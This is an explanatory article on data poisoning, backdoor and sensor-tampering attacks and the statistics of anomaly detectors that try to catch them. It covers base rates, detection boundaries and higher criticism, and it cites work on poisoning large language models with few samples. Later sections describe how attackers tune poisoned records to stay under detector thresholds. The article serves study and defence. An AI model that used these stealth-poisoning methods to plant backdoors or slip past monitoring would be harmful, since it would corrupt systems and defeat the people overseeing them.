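# Small and sparse data attacks and the anomaly detectors meant to catch them

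## Data attacks, anomaly detectors and their error rates

A data attack is the deliberate alteration or insertion of data that a computer system learns from or acts on. For example, a spammer might send a mail provider junk messages padded with ordinary office vocabulary so that the next version of its spam filter blocks legitimate mail, or a saboteur might feed false temperature readings to a plant's controller. A common defence is an anomaly detector, a program that compares each record with normal ones and flags those that stand out. Anomaly detectors do well against crude tampering but have more trouble when an attacker alters very few records, or changes each one so slightly that it still resembles its neighbours. However, such limited attacks often achieve less.

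### Points of entry

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks on machine-learning systems by the stage at which they happen. During training, a model adjusts its parameters to fit a set of examples, and an attacker can poison the model by inserting or modifying some of those examples. The earliest case in the taxonomy dates from 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters, much like the one described above, followed in 2008.

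In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a model already in use, rather than its training data. The altered input stays close to the original, often so close that a person sees no difference, but the model misclassifies it.

Attackers can also tamper with streams of sensor readings. A control system acts on measurements from meters and thermometers, and an attacker who controls a few of those sensors can report false values whether or not the system uses machine learning. Because the readings arrive in order, a defender can check each one against those before it. Vassilev and colleagues describe industrial detectors that operators often retrain on data from the running plant, because normal signals drift over time. An attacker can mimic the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the detector then misses the real attack.

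### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by goal. An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's error rate on ordinary test data. A targeted attack is meant to make the model misclassify test samples the attacker has picked. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned training records contain a specific pattern, the trigger, and a label the attacker has chosen. The model learns to link the two and later assigns that label to any input that contains the trigger.

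Terminology varies between papers. Vassilev and colleagues call indiscriminate attacks "availability" attacks, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) classifies backdoors as targeted attacks.

The attacker's goal affects how easily a defender notices the attack. Indiscriminate poisoning is usually easy to notice because it lowers accuracy and the other standard performance measures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out. A model with a backdoor can keep its accuracy on clean inputs, so a defender can't rely on accuracy alone and has to examine the data or the model itself. Backdoors also require more access, because the attacker must control some of the test inputs as well as some of the training data.

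The measure of damage also depends on the type of attack. For indiscriminate poisoning, it is the added test error. For a backdoor, it is the success rate, or the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label. For sensor attacks, it is typically the error in the system's estimate of its own state. Comparisons across studies therefore need some care, since a three-point rise in test error and a 3% backdoor success rate are different kinds of damage.

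### Three budgets

An attacker can limit how many records they alter, how many features they alter in each record, and how large each change is. A feature is one number in a record, such as the brightness of a pixel or the number of times a word appears.

The poison count is the number of poisoned records, and the poisoning rate is that number as a share of the data set. A rate that researchers call small can be large. In a table of existing attacks, Cinà and colleagues use "small" for anything up to 10% of the training set, or 100,000 records in a set of a million.

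The other two budgets require a way to measure a change, and the standard way is to use a norm. Suppose the attacker adds the vector (3, 0, −4, 0) to a record with four features.

- The L0 norm counts the entries that are not zero. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of 3² + 0² + (−4)² + 0², which is 5.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here it is 4.

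(L0 is not technically a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count the same, but it is commonly called one.) Limiting one of these measures does not determine the others. The vector (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) also has an L2 norm of 5, but it changes every feature by only 2.5. A detector that checks for a single extreme value is more likely to catch the original vector, while one that measures total distance treats both the same.

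Some attacks fall partly outside this scheme. In label flipping, the attacker gives a record the wrong label without changing its features. Clean-label poisoning makes slight changes to a record's features, and its label still looks correct.

"Sparse" is ambiguous in this field. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack on a video classifier sparse if it perturbs few frames and dense if it perturbs all of them. Elsewhere, the word can refer to few records in a data set, few features in a record, or few sensors in a network. An attack can be sparse in one sense but not another. For example, adding a bright patch to the corner of every tenth training image changes few pixels per image but many images.

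### Scores and thresholds

An anomaly detector scores how unusual each record looks and flags those whose score reaches a threshold τ. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) writes the score as s_β(x, y), where x is the record's features, y is its label, and β is what the detector has learned about normal data, such as the average record of each class. The feasible set contains all records that would pass, including ones that nobody has written yet. Sanitization means removing the flagged records before training.

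Detectors differ mainly in the score:

- Distance to the class centre: the score is the L2 distance between a record and the average of all records with the same label.
- Nearest neighbours: the score is the distance to the k-th closest record, so that a record with no company scores high. Koh and colleagues set k to 5.
- Training loss: the defender trains a model on all the data and scores each record by how badly the model fits it.
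- Isolation forest, a widely used detector outside the set that Koh and colleagues tested: the algorithm splits the data at random values of random features, and records that end up alone after few splits score high.

A record's anomaly score depends on where the record ends up, as well as on the size of the attacker's change. Suppose a class has its centre at zero in all four features, the detector flags records more than 6 from that centre, and the attacker adds (3, 0, −4, 0). A record that starts at the centre moves to a distance of 5 and passes. A record at (0, 0, −3, 0) moves to (3, 0, −7, 0), a distance of about 7.6, and is flagged. A record at (0, 0, 4, 0) moves to (3, 0, 0, 0), which brings it closer to the centre, from 4 to 3. The defender normally never sees the original records and can only judge how unusual each one looks now, so the attacker is free to choose records that will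 stay under the threshold after the change.

Two rates describe how well a detector works at a given threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags, and the detection rate is the share of altered records that it flags. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, stresses that the two rates move together. Both are 100% if the detector flags every record and zero if it flags none. Between these extremes, lowering the threshold catches more altered records but also causes more false alarms.

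The rates above concern single records, but a defender may instead want to know whether anyone has altered the data set at all. Among the defences that Cinà and colleagues survey, sanitization has to pick out the bad records, whereas model inspection gives one verdict on a whole trained model. That verdict can draw on many small irregularities, none of which would be convincing alone. But it does not tell the defender which records to delete, and it too depends on how much of the data is poisoned. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes the unusually low detection rates in its main experiments to a deliberately low poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a detector called MMBD caught between 66% and 98% of cases across four kinds of backdoor.

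### The base rate

When altered records are rare, even a detector with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an attacker has altered 250 of the 1,000,000 records in a data set, a poisoning rate of 0.025%. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 225 of the altered records and miss 25. It would also flag about 10,000 of the 999,750 clean records, so only about 2% of its roughly 10,200 alarms would be correct.

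Catching all 250 altered records would raise the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) only from 2.2% to 2.4%. The false positive rate affects precision far more, as the next table shows with the detection rate held at 90%.

| False positive rate | Clean records flagged | Altered records flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 225 | 2% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 225 | 18% |
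| 0.01% | about 100 | 225 | 69% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 225 | 96% |

The table understates the defender's difficulty, because raising the threshold to lower the false positive rate will normally also lose some of the 225.

Axelsson made the same point about intruders on a computer network. The journal version of his paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), assumes a site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 clean records, two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. With one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be, and he expected that nobody would care about the alarms by then. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates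 of around 1%, with rare exceptions at 0.1%.

A poisoning rate of 0.025% is far below what most tests of poison detectors use. *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025), for example, compares detectors at 5%, 10% and 15%, and reports near-perfect precision for two of them. At a rate of 10%, the detector in the example above, with the same error rates, would flag 90,000 altered records and 9,000 clean ones, for a precision of 91%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends precision as a measure for rare attacks but warns that it misleads when the test data contain too many attacks. Very low rates are a realistic worry for large training sets. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples needed to attack a large language model hardly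 grows with the size of the training set, so larger sets can be attacked at lower rates.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the defender does with the flagged records. An analyst who must read 10,200 of them to find 225 bad ones will probably give up. A defender who deletes everything flagged loses 1% of the clean data, which may be tolerable, though most of the clean records lost will be unusual ones. The 25 altered records that the detector missed are a more serious problem for that defender.

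The defender may still be able to tell whether the data set as a whole has been tampered with by counting the alarms. A clean set of a million records would produce about 10,000 alarms, give or take about 100 by chance if the alarms are independent of one another. The altered set produces about 10,220. That excess is a little over twice the chance variation, so it is weak evidence of an attack, even though the defender could not trust any single alarm.

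It counts, however, only if the defender knows the false positive rate very precisely, which is hard to do. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a clustering detector on unpoisoned data. On a set of medical images, the false positive rate was zero in all five training runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, it could reach 3% depending on the random seed. On a million records, a swing of that size would produce 30,000 extra alarms and hide an excess of 220.

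### Damage below the threshold

Koh and colleagues describe the intuition behind sanitization, which is that poisoned records that look like clean ones should do little to change what the model learns, so an effective attacker has to use records that stand out. If this always held, a threshold on how unusual a record can be would also limit the damage an attacker could do.

Experiments support it only in part. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) tested attacks that other researchers had designed to do maximum damage, without considering detection. The poisoned records lay far from the genuine ones, and filtering removed much of their effect. Plain label flipping did less harm to an unprotected model but was much harder to detect, and it did more harm than the other attacks when the filter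 was in place. Koh and colleagues later built attacks that do as much damage as possible while still passing the filter.

*RPP* (2026), which presents a method for detecting backdoor samples, reports that on very unbalanced data a poisoning rate of 0.3% can give a backdoor success rate above 95%. But when the poisoning rate was held fixed and the trigger was shrunk below the size at which the method guarantees detection, every attack tested had difficulty keeping a high success rate. Vassilev and colleagues describe a general trade-off between an attack's success and its detectability. How steep that trade-off is depends on the model, the detector and the attacker's budgets. It determines how much damage an attacker can do while staying below a detection threshold, and therefore how useful the threshold is.

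## Why small or rare changes are statistically hard to see

A threshold can separate clean records from altered ones only to the extent that their scores differ, and the scores hardly differ when an attacker changes few records or changes them slightly. Statisticians have worked out how small the difference can get before every possible test fails. This limit is lower for detecting that someone has tampered with a data set than for identifying which records they altered.

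### The best possible test

Suppose that clean data follow a distribution P0 and altered data follow P1, where the data can be one record or a whole data set. A test's false positive rate is the chance that it raises an alarm under P0, and its detection rate is the chance that it does so under P1.

The best test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio, p1(x)/p0(x), exceeds a threshold. This ratio compares how probable the observed data x are under the altered and clean distributions. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate has a higher detection rate. Suppose a single reading follows N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, when clean and N(1,1) when altered. The likelihood ratio is then exp(x − ½), which rises with x, so the best test is a threshold on x. A threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5% and a detection rate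 of only 26%.

The total variation distance between P0 and P1 is the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate that any test can reach. Equivalently, the false positive rate and the miss rate (one minus the detection rate) always add up to at least one minus the total variation distance (Cai and Wu, 2018, *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*). For the single reading, the distance is 0.38. A threshold of ½ reaches this gap, with a detection rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%.

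Total variation is awkward for large data sets because, unlike the KL divergence, it does not add up across independent records. The KL divergence of clean data relative to altered data is the average of ln(p0/p1) over clean records, and n independent records have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance, and therefore every test, to at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. For the single reading, D is ½, so Pinsker's limit is 0.50, somewhat above the true 0.38. Once D passes 2, the limit is useless because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality instead limits the distance to √(1 − exp(−D)), which always stays below 1. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's limit is the tighter of the two up to a divergence of about 1.594.

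Patil, Morgenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks*, use the KL divergence to measure the stealth of attacks on control systems. They use it because the error rates of the Neyman-Pearson test are generally hard to calculate for such systems, whereas an attacker or a defender can optimise the divergence directly.

The divergence also determines how fast evidence builds up. By the Chernoff-Stein lemma, if the defender holds the false positive rate fixed, the best test's miss rate after n samples falls roughly as exp(−nD). TU Berlin's *Applications to Error Probability Analysis* gives the standard form, in which D is the divergence of clean data relative to altered data. Patil and colleagues reverse the order, but for a normal distribution shifted by m, both orders give m²/2.

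The lemma describes the long run, and it can be far off when data is limited. If an attacker shifts every record by 0.1, each one contributes 0.005 to the divergence, and a thousand of them contribute 5. The best test with a 5% false positive rate misses 6.5% of such attacks, while the formula exp(−5) gives a miss rate of 0.7%. Patil and colleagues themselves caution that the KL divergence may not be the right measure of stealth when the defender has only a limited stretch of data.

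### Why rarity counts twice

In that example the attacker shifted every record. An attack that is sparse in records leaves most of them unchanged. The usual model is a mixture in which a share e of the values comes from N(m,1) and the rest from N(0,1). Donoho and Jin (2004) studied this model in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, with applications in mind such as the early detection of a bioweapon, when a few monitoring sites show slightly raised rates of a symptom and nobody knows which sites to watch. For a data attack, each value can be a record's anomaly score, rescaled so that clean scores have mean 0 and variance 1. Then e is the poisoning rate, and m is how far the perturbation shifts the score.

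For a value that is certainly altered, the likelihood ratio is L(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). For a value from the mixture it is 1 + e(L(x) − 1), so the mixture departs from the clean distribution by the proportion e(L(x) − 1). The chi-square distance is the average of the square of this departure over clean data:

χ² = e² × average of (L − 1)²
 = e² × (average of L² − 1)
 = e² (exp(m²) − 1)

The second line follows because L averages 1 over clean data, and the third because L² = exp(2mx − m²) averages exp(m²) when x is standard normal. When the departures are small, the KL divergence is about half the chi-square distance, so the evidence per record also shrinks with the square of e.

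A simpler calculation shows where the square comes from. Suppose the defender adds up all n values. The altered records raise the total by nem on average, but chance alone moves it by about √n, so the signal is em√n times the noise. If the attacker halves the poisoning rate, the defender needs four times as many records for the same ratio. Detecting a shift in 1% of records therefore takes ten thousand times as much data as detecting the same shift in all of them.

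When the size of the change, m, is small, exp(m²) − 1 is close to m², so halving the size weakens the defender's evidence as much as halving the rate. The evidence grows much faster when m is larger. Going from m = 1 to m = 2 multiplies it by about 31, and going from 2 to 3 by about 150. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore does better to spread a fixed total change over many records than to concentrate it in a few, at least against a defender who runs the best test on the whole data set.

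### A million records

In the base-rate example, an attacker altered 250 of 1,000,000 records. If m = 1, a check that flags every value above 3 will flag about 1,350 clean values and 6 altered ones. Counting the flags does not reveal the attack either, because the number of clean values flagged varies by chance by about 37 in either direction.

No test on these values can detect the attack reliably. The chi-square distance per record is 0.00025² × (exp(1) − 1), or about 1.07 × 10⁻⁷. For n independent records the distance is (1 + χ²)ⁿ − 1, which comes to 0.113 here. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of that, or 0.17, so any test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by no more than about 17 percentage points. A defender who accepts a false alarm on 5% of clean data sets will catch at most 22% of such attacks. This bound is slightly loose, as a normal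 approximation to the likelihood ratio puts the largest achievable gap at about 13 points.

Larger changes make the altered values easier to see. The table gives the expected number of altered values, out of 250, above two thresholds.

| Shift m | Altered values above 3 (alongside about 1,350 clean) | Altered values above 4.5 (alongside about 3 clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 24 | 1 |
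| 3 | 125 | 17 |
| 4 | 210 | 77 |
| 6 | 250 | 233 |

At m = 6, the altered values can be detected individually, and a threshold of 4.5 catches 93% of them with about three false alarms.

### The detection boundary

Somewhere between m = 1 and m = 6, tampering becomes detectable. Yuri Ingster located the point for normal data in the 1990s, and Donoho and Jin restated his result in a form that is now standard. It describes what happens as the data set grows, so it ties the attack to the number of records n through two exponents. The poisoning rate is e = n^(−β), so a larger β means a rarer attack. The shift is m = √(2r ln n), so a larger r means a bigger change. The boundary has two parts:

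- r = β − ½, for β between ½ and ¾
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between ¾ and 1

As n grows, both error rates of the best test fall to zero if r lies above the boundary, but the test becomes no better than guessing if r lies below it.

In a data set of a million records, β = ½ corresponds to 1,000 altered records and β = ¾ to about 32. When more than 1,000 are altered, even a small shift can show up in the total of all the values.

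When between 32 and 1,000 records are altered, the boundary lies where ne² exp(m²) = 1. This is roughly where the chi-square distance, summed over all n records, reaches one. With 250 altered records, ne² is 1/16, so the boundary is at m² = ln 16, or m = 1.67.

With fewer than about 32 altered records, the chi-square calculation overstates how easily the defender can detect tampering. Values near 2m contribute most to it, and these are now so extreme that a sample of a million is unlikely to contain any. The defender has to rely on the largest values in the sample instead. The largest of n clean values is roughly √(2 ln n), or 5.3 for a million, and the largest of k altered values is roughly m + √(2 ln k). Tampering becomes detectable when the largest altered value exceeds the largest clean one, which for ten altered records happens at m = 3.1. Cai and Wu treat both cases with the Hellinger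 distance, which is related to total variation and has a fixed maximum, so rare extreme values can't inflate it without limit.

The boundary of 1.7 for 250 altered records applies in the limit of ever larger data sets, and a million records are too few for detection to change sharply there. If the defender accepts a 5% false positive rate, the best test catches only about a quarter of attacks at m = 1.7, a little over half at m = 2, and well over 90% at m = 2.5. Donoho and Jin likewise warn that the required sample can become enormous close to the boundary.

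More data helps the defender only if the number of altered records grows with it. If the data set grew to 100 million records at the same poisoning rate, it would contain 25,000 altered records, and the attack would start to become detectable at a shift of about 0.4. If the attacker still altered only 250, the boundary would rise from 1.7 to 2.7. The second case applies to any attack that needs a nearly constant number of poisoned records, as some backdoors in language models appear to.

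### Higher criticism

The Neyman-Pearson test for the mixture requires the defender to know e and m, which an attacker will not disclose. Donoho and Jin showed that a fairly simple statistic, higher criticism, reaches the same detection boundary without requiring either value.

The idea comes from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, but a senior colleague points out that chance alone would be expected to produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the whole set of results by measuring how many standard deviations the number of significant results lies above the number expected by chance, which is −0.43 for the psychologist.

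Donoho and Jin repeat this comparison at every significance level, not only at 5%, and keep the largest result. The defender first converts each value to a p-value, the probability that a clean value would be at least as large. For each level α up to some maximum, often ½, the defender finds the fraction F(α) of p-values that are at or below α. The statistic is

HC = the largest value of √n (F(α) − α) / √(α(1 − α))

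A large value means that the data set contains too many unusual records at some level of unusualness. The defender does not need to guess that level beforehand.

Altered values are most common around m, but the excess tends to show further out, because the many clean values around m hide it. For weak attacks the best place to look is near 2m, where both kinds are rare but the altered ones form a larger share. At m = 1.7 in the million-record example, the defender would expect 337 clean values above 3.4, give or take 18. The attack adds 11, too few to distinguish from chance variation, so the asymptotic boundary is again a poor guide to what can be detected in a data set of this size. At m = 3, about 3 clean values and 17 altered ones lie above 4.5, an excess of nine times the chance variation.

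Searching over many levels also raises the score of clean data, so the defender needs a higher threshold than for a single comparison. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give a simulated threshold of 3.30 for n = 125,000 values and a 5% false positive rate, and the threshold rises very slowly with n. These figures are for a version of the statistic that ignores p-values below 1/n. If those p-values are included, a single extreme clean value can produce a very high score, and the defender needs a threshold of about 31 instead of 5 to hold the false positive rate at one in a thousand.

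In their simulations, the method works well when the attack is moderately strong. When 1,000 of a million values had a mean of 2, the scores of altered data sets were well separated from those of clean ones over 100 repetitions. The method does much worse nearer the boundary. In one case from the 2004 paper, with r = 0.05 and β = ½, the expected signal is only 1.6 at a million records. At ten billion it is 2.3, still below the theoretical typical score of about 2.5 for clean data of that size.

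The simpler method of checking only the largest value in the data set works as well as higher criticism when altered records are very rare. But when 250 in a million records are altered, its boundary is m = 1.9, compared with 1.7 for higher criticism. The standard procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of alarms that are wrong) has the same weakness, because it also relies on individual values that stand out.

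### Detecting tampering and finding the records

An internet provider monitoring many servers may want to know whether any of them is behaving abnormally, or which ones are. *Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) uses this example to distinguish the two problems, which have different limits. A defender who wants to list the abnormal records has to judge each record separately, starting each time from the low base rate.

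The million-record example has about 4,000 clean records for every altered one. A record is therefore more likely altered than clean only if its value is more than about 4,000 times as probable among altered records as among clean ones. A typical altered record has the value m, where this likelihood ratio is exp(m²/2), which reaches 4,000 at m = 4.07. If m is smaller, a record with that value is more likely clean than altered, judging by its value alone.

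In terms of the two exponents, this limit is the line r = β. Below the line, even the best method makes about as many mistakes (missed records plus false alarms) as there are altered records, so a defender who flagged nothing would do equally well. Above it, the defender can find most of the altered records (Jin and Ke, 2014, *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*). A complete and error-free list requires a much larger change, with r above (1 + √(1 − β))², a threshold of m = 8.6 in the example.

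As with 1.7, the change at 4.07 is gradual in a finite data set. At m = 4, a threshold of 4 flags 125 of the 250 altered records, along with 32 clean ones. At m = 3, the defender can already identify, with fair confidence, the 17 altered records above 4.5 in the table, but the other 233 remain undetected.

Between the two limits, a defender can be nearly certain that someone altered the data but have little idea which records were altered. At m = 2.5, the best test on the whole data set almost always succeeds, but a record with a value of 4, which looks extreme, has only about a one-in-five chance of having been altered. The defender could refuse the data or ask the supplier for a fresh copy, but sanitization would remove mostly clean records and leave most of the attack in place.

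Collecting more records at the same poisoning rate makes tampering easier to detect but does not close this gap, because the figure of 4.07 depends only on the ratio of clean to altered records. Measuring each record several times does help if the errors are independent, because averaging reduces the noise relative to the shift. Gao and Stoev calculate that at β = ¾ a defender who can just detect an attack needs three times as many measurements to find most of the affected items and nine times as many to find all of them exactly. With 250 altered records in a million, the defender needs about 6 and 27 times as many. Repeated measurement is often possible with a sensor but not with a training image, which has only one set of pixels. For surveillance systems that can choose their measurements, *Detecting a Vector Based on Linear Measurements* (2011) recommends detecting a signal before trying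 to locate it.

### When the clean distribution is uncertain

These calculations assume that the defender knows the clean distribution exactly, that the values are independent, and that every altered value comes from the same normal distribution, shifted by m. Real data do not fully satisfy any of these conditions.

The distribution of the altered values matters because weak attacks are detectable mostly through altered values that happen to fall far beyond m. Cai and Wu quote a formula for altered values whose variance differs from that of clean ones. In the million-record example, it gives a boundary of m = 2.0 if the altered values have half the clean variance, and m = 1.2 if they have one and a half times the clean variance. An attacker can therefore make detection somewhat harder by keeping the altered scores close together. Cai and Wu also extend the theory well beyond normal distributions,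 and higher criticism still reaches the boundary under fairly mild conditions. When the goal is to identify exactly which records were altered, however, Gao and Stoev find no sharp boundary for threshold methods if the noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large clean values are not especially rare.

Gao and Stoev call independence "an exception rather than the rule" in applications. Records from the same source, or readings from neighbouring sensors, tend to be unusual together, so the number of alarms varies more than it would if they were independent. In a million records, a correlation of 0.00001 between every pair of alarms multiplies the variance of the count by 11. An excess that would be three standard deviations under independence is then less than one. In their 2015 review, Donoho and Jin report that ordinary higher criticism can perform poorly under strong correlation. If the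 defender knows the correlations or can estimate them accurately, a modified version can exploit them, which makes detection easier than it would be without them.

Errors in the defender's estimate of the clean distribution are probably the most damaging, because the attack itself changes that distribution only slightly. Suppose the true standard deviation of clean values is 1.01 and the defender believes it is 1. About 1,490 clean values will then lie above 3, where the defender expects 1,350. This false excess of nearly 140 is almost four times the chance variation and far larger than the 24 altered values that an attack with m = 1.7 would put there. A defender who estimates the standard deviation from 5,000 verified clean records should expect an error of about 0.01. If the defender estimates it from the suspect data, the altered records affect the estimate too.

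Donoho and Jin met a version of this problem in medical data. They applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia to test whether any genes differed between the types. The textbook distribution for genes that do not differ often fits such data badly, so they first rescaled the scores using the data's own mean and standard deviation. Assuming the rescaled scores were normal, they put the probability of so high a result by chance at about 1 in 20,000. When they instead estimated it by randomly shuffling the data, it was about 1 in 100. The result was still significant, but the choice of baseline had changed the estimated probability by a factor of 200.

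## Attacks that trade damage for a normal appearance

The calculations so far took the size of the attacker's change as given. In practice the attacker chooses it, and a larger change usually harms the model more but is easier to detect. Researchers treat this choice as an optimization problem, at first maximizing only the damage and later adding a penalty for looking unusual.

### Optimization on two levels

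An attacker who poisons training data can't set the model's parameters directly. They can only choose records and wait for the victim to train on them, so the problem has one optimization inside another:

- Outer level: the attacker chooses poisoned records P to maximize the damage A(w*).
- Inner level: the victim trains on the clean data D together with P, which gives the parameters w* with the lowest training loss.

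The damage A is usually the trained model's error on a separate set of clean records. The attacker starts with some candidate records, trains a copy of the victim's model on them and the clean data, and measures the error. The attacker then calculates how a small change to each candidate record would alter the trained parameters, and therefore the error, moves each record in the direction that raises the error, and repeats the process. The exact problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no fast way to solve it is known, so this procedure finds strong attacks but not necessarily the strongest. Most studies also assume the attacker knows the training data and the model, in order to find the worst case.

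A small example shows where the records end up. Suppose the victim fits a line through the origin, y = wx, to 100 clean records. The average of x² is 1, and the labels scatter around the true line with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker adds k records at x = 1, each with a label r above the clean line. The fitted slope then rises by

kr / (100 + k)

and the mean squared error on new data rises by the square of that. A single record 3 above the line raises the slope by 0.03, and one 30 above it raises the slope by 0.3. Ten times the distance does a hundred times the damage, and there is no distance at which going further stops paying. An attacker who cares only about damage will therefore put the record as far out as the system allows.

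Paudice and colleagues show the same effect in a classifier. They drew 25 records from each of two classes, added one poisoned record, and let the attacker move it anywhere inside a square box. The model's error grew as the record moved away from the real data, and the record ended up on the edge of the box.

### What a filter removes

Such records are easy to filter out. Paudice and colleagues gave the defender a set of trusted records, trained one outlier detector per class on them, and set each threshold so that 99% of the trusted records would pass. The table gives test errors when the attacker adds poisoned records equal to 20% of the training set.

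| Data and attack | Clean data, no filter | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, optimized records | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s, optimized records | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Spam, random label flips | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

The filter undid less than half of the damage from random label flips, probably because many spam messages look enough like ordinary mail to pass for it. When the attacker instead flipped the labels that would cause the largest errors, filtering worked well on the digits but only partly on the spam.

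Nobody designed the label flips to evade a filter, so an attacker who deliberately limited how unusual the records looked might do even better.

### A penalty for standing out

Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, put the detector into the attacker's objective. The attacker maximizes

W′ = W − φΛ(x)

where W is the damage, Λ(x) measures how much the poisoned record x looks like an outlier, and φ is the weight on that penalty. Their target was LASSO, a linear model that drops less useful features by setting their weights to zero.

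In the experiments, the penalty was zero if the poisoned record lay within a set distance of its nearest clean neighbour and infinite otherwise. The penalty therefore acts as a hard limit, and the attacker adjusts the distance instead of the weight. Frederickson and colleagues also tried a graded penalty based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, but it changed abruptly whenever a different record became the k-th nearest, and the search tended to get stuck.

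They first tested the original attack, without a penalty, on three data sets: spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. For each, they mixed two poisoned records with 40 clean ones and ranked all 42 with four detectors. Three of the detectors (a distance threshold, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data) always ranked the poisoned records as the most unusual. With the penalty and a distance limit of 1, the poisoned records usually no longer ranked at the top, and they often scored well below many clean ones. The comparison covers only the rankings, not how much damage the better-hidden records still did.

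A third experiment did measure damage, on artificial data with two classes. Without a detector, one poisoned record among 50 clean ones cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a detector, the attacker had to keep the record close to the clean data, and accuracy fell only to about 94%. The detector thus prevented roughly three quarters of the loss, even though the attacker knew how it worked. The result was nearly the same for all three detector thresholds tested.

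Frederickson and colleagues expected the same trade-off in other models that do not react strongly to small changes in their training data. They also argued that the more robust a model is, the more conspicuous an attack of a given strength must be. They supported this second claim with a diagram and some earlier results but did not test it.

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) replaced the fixed distance with a second neural network, which learns to tell poisoned records from genuine ones. A generator network then produces records that raise the victim's error while evading this detector. When the researchers gave evasion some weight, the poisoned records moved into the region where the two classes overlap, close to the classifier's decision boundary. A record there looks plausible under either label, so a wrong label does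 harm without making the record an outlier. When they gave evasion no weight, the records again moved far from both classes.

### Damage and risk on one scale

The most thorough recent treatment concerns regression, where the model predicts a number. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, let the attacker maximize

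α × damage − (1 − α) × risk

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the attacker ignores detection, and lower values give stealthier attacks.

The risk is difficult to define. With the obvious definition, the squared distance r² between a poisoned record and the line that the victim would fit to clean data, no value of α favors an intermediate distance. Damage in the example above also grows with r², so the combined objective is r² times some number. The best place for the record is as far out as possible if that number is positive and exactly on the line if it is negative.

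Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead shift the clean line up by σ and down by σ, where σ is the typical distance of clean records from the line. They multiply the losses of the poisoned records on the two shifted lines. For a single record, leaving out a constant factor, this gives

risk = (r − σ)² × (r + σ)² = (r² − σ²)²

The risk is zero at a distance of σ from the clean line, and at large distances it grows with the fourth power of the distance. Damage grows only with the square, so the best distance now increases gradually as α rises. Even the most cautious attacker places the record a distance σ from the line, where it still shifts the slope. If the errors are normal, about a third of clean records lie at least that far away.

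The two objectives also need a common scale. One record among 101 does very little damage, while its risk can be in the thousands. In the example, if the attacker uses the raw values, the best distance stays between 1 and 1.05 for every α up to 0.999 and then jumps to the edge of the permitted range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same jump in their synthetic data and fixed it by dividing the risk by its value in an attack with α = 1, and the damage by the model's error before the attacker adds the current batch of records. With this correction and a permitted range of 10, the best distance in the example is 1.3 at α = 0.6, 2.3 at α = 0.9 and 7 at α = 0.99.

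### Defences that do more harm than good

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on four data sets: loan interest rates (3,361 training records), heart disease (1,599), Boston house prices (253) and the energy use of household appliances (9,868). The poisoning rate ranged from zero to 45%. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence, so the attack was not adaptive.

They tried three existing defences. TRIM fits the model, keeps the records with the smallest errors, refits on those, and repeats. Huber regression keeps all the records but gives large errors less influence than ordinary regression does. SEVER removes records that pull the parameters unusually hard in a shared direction.

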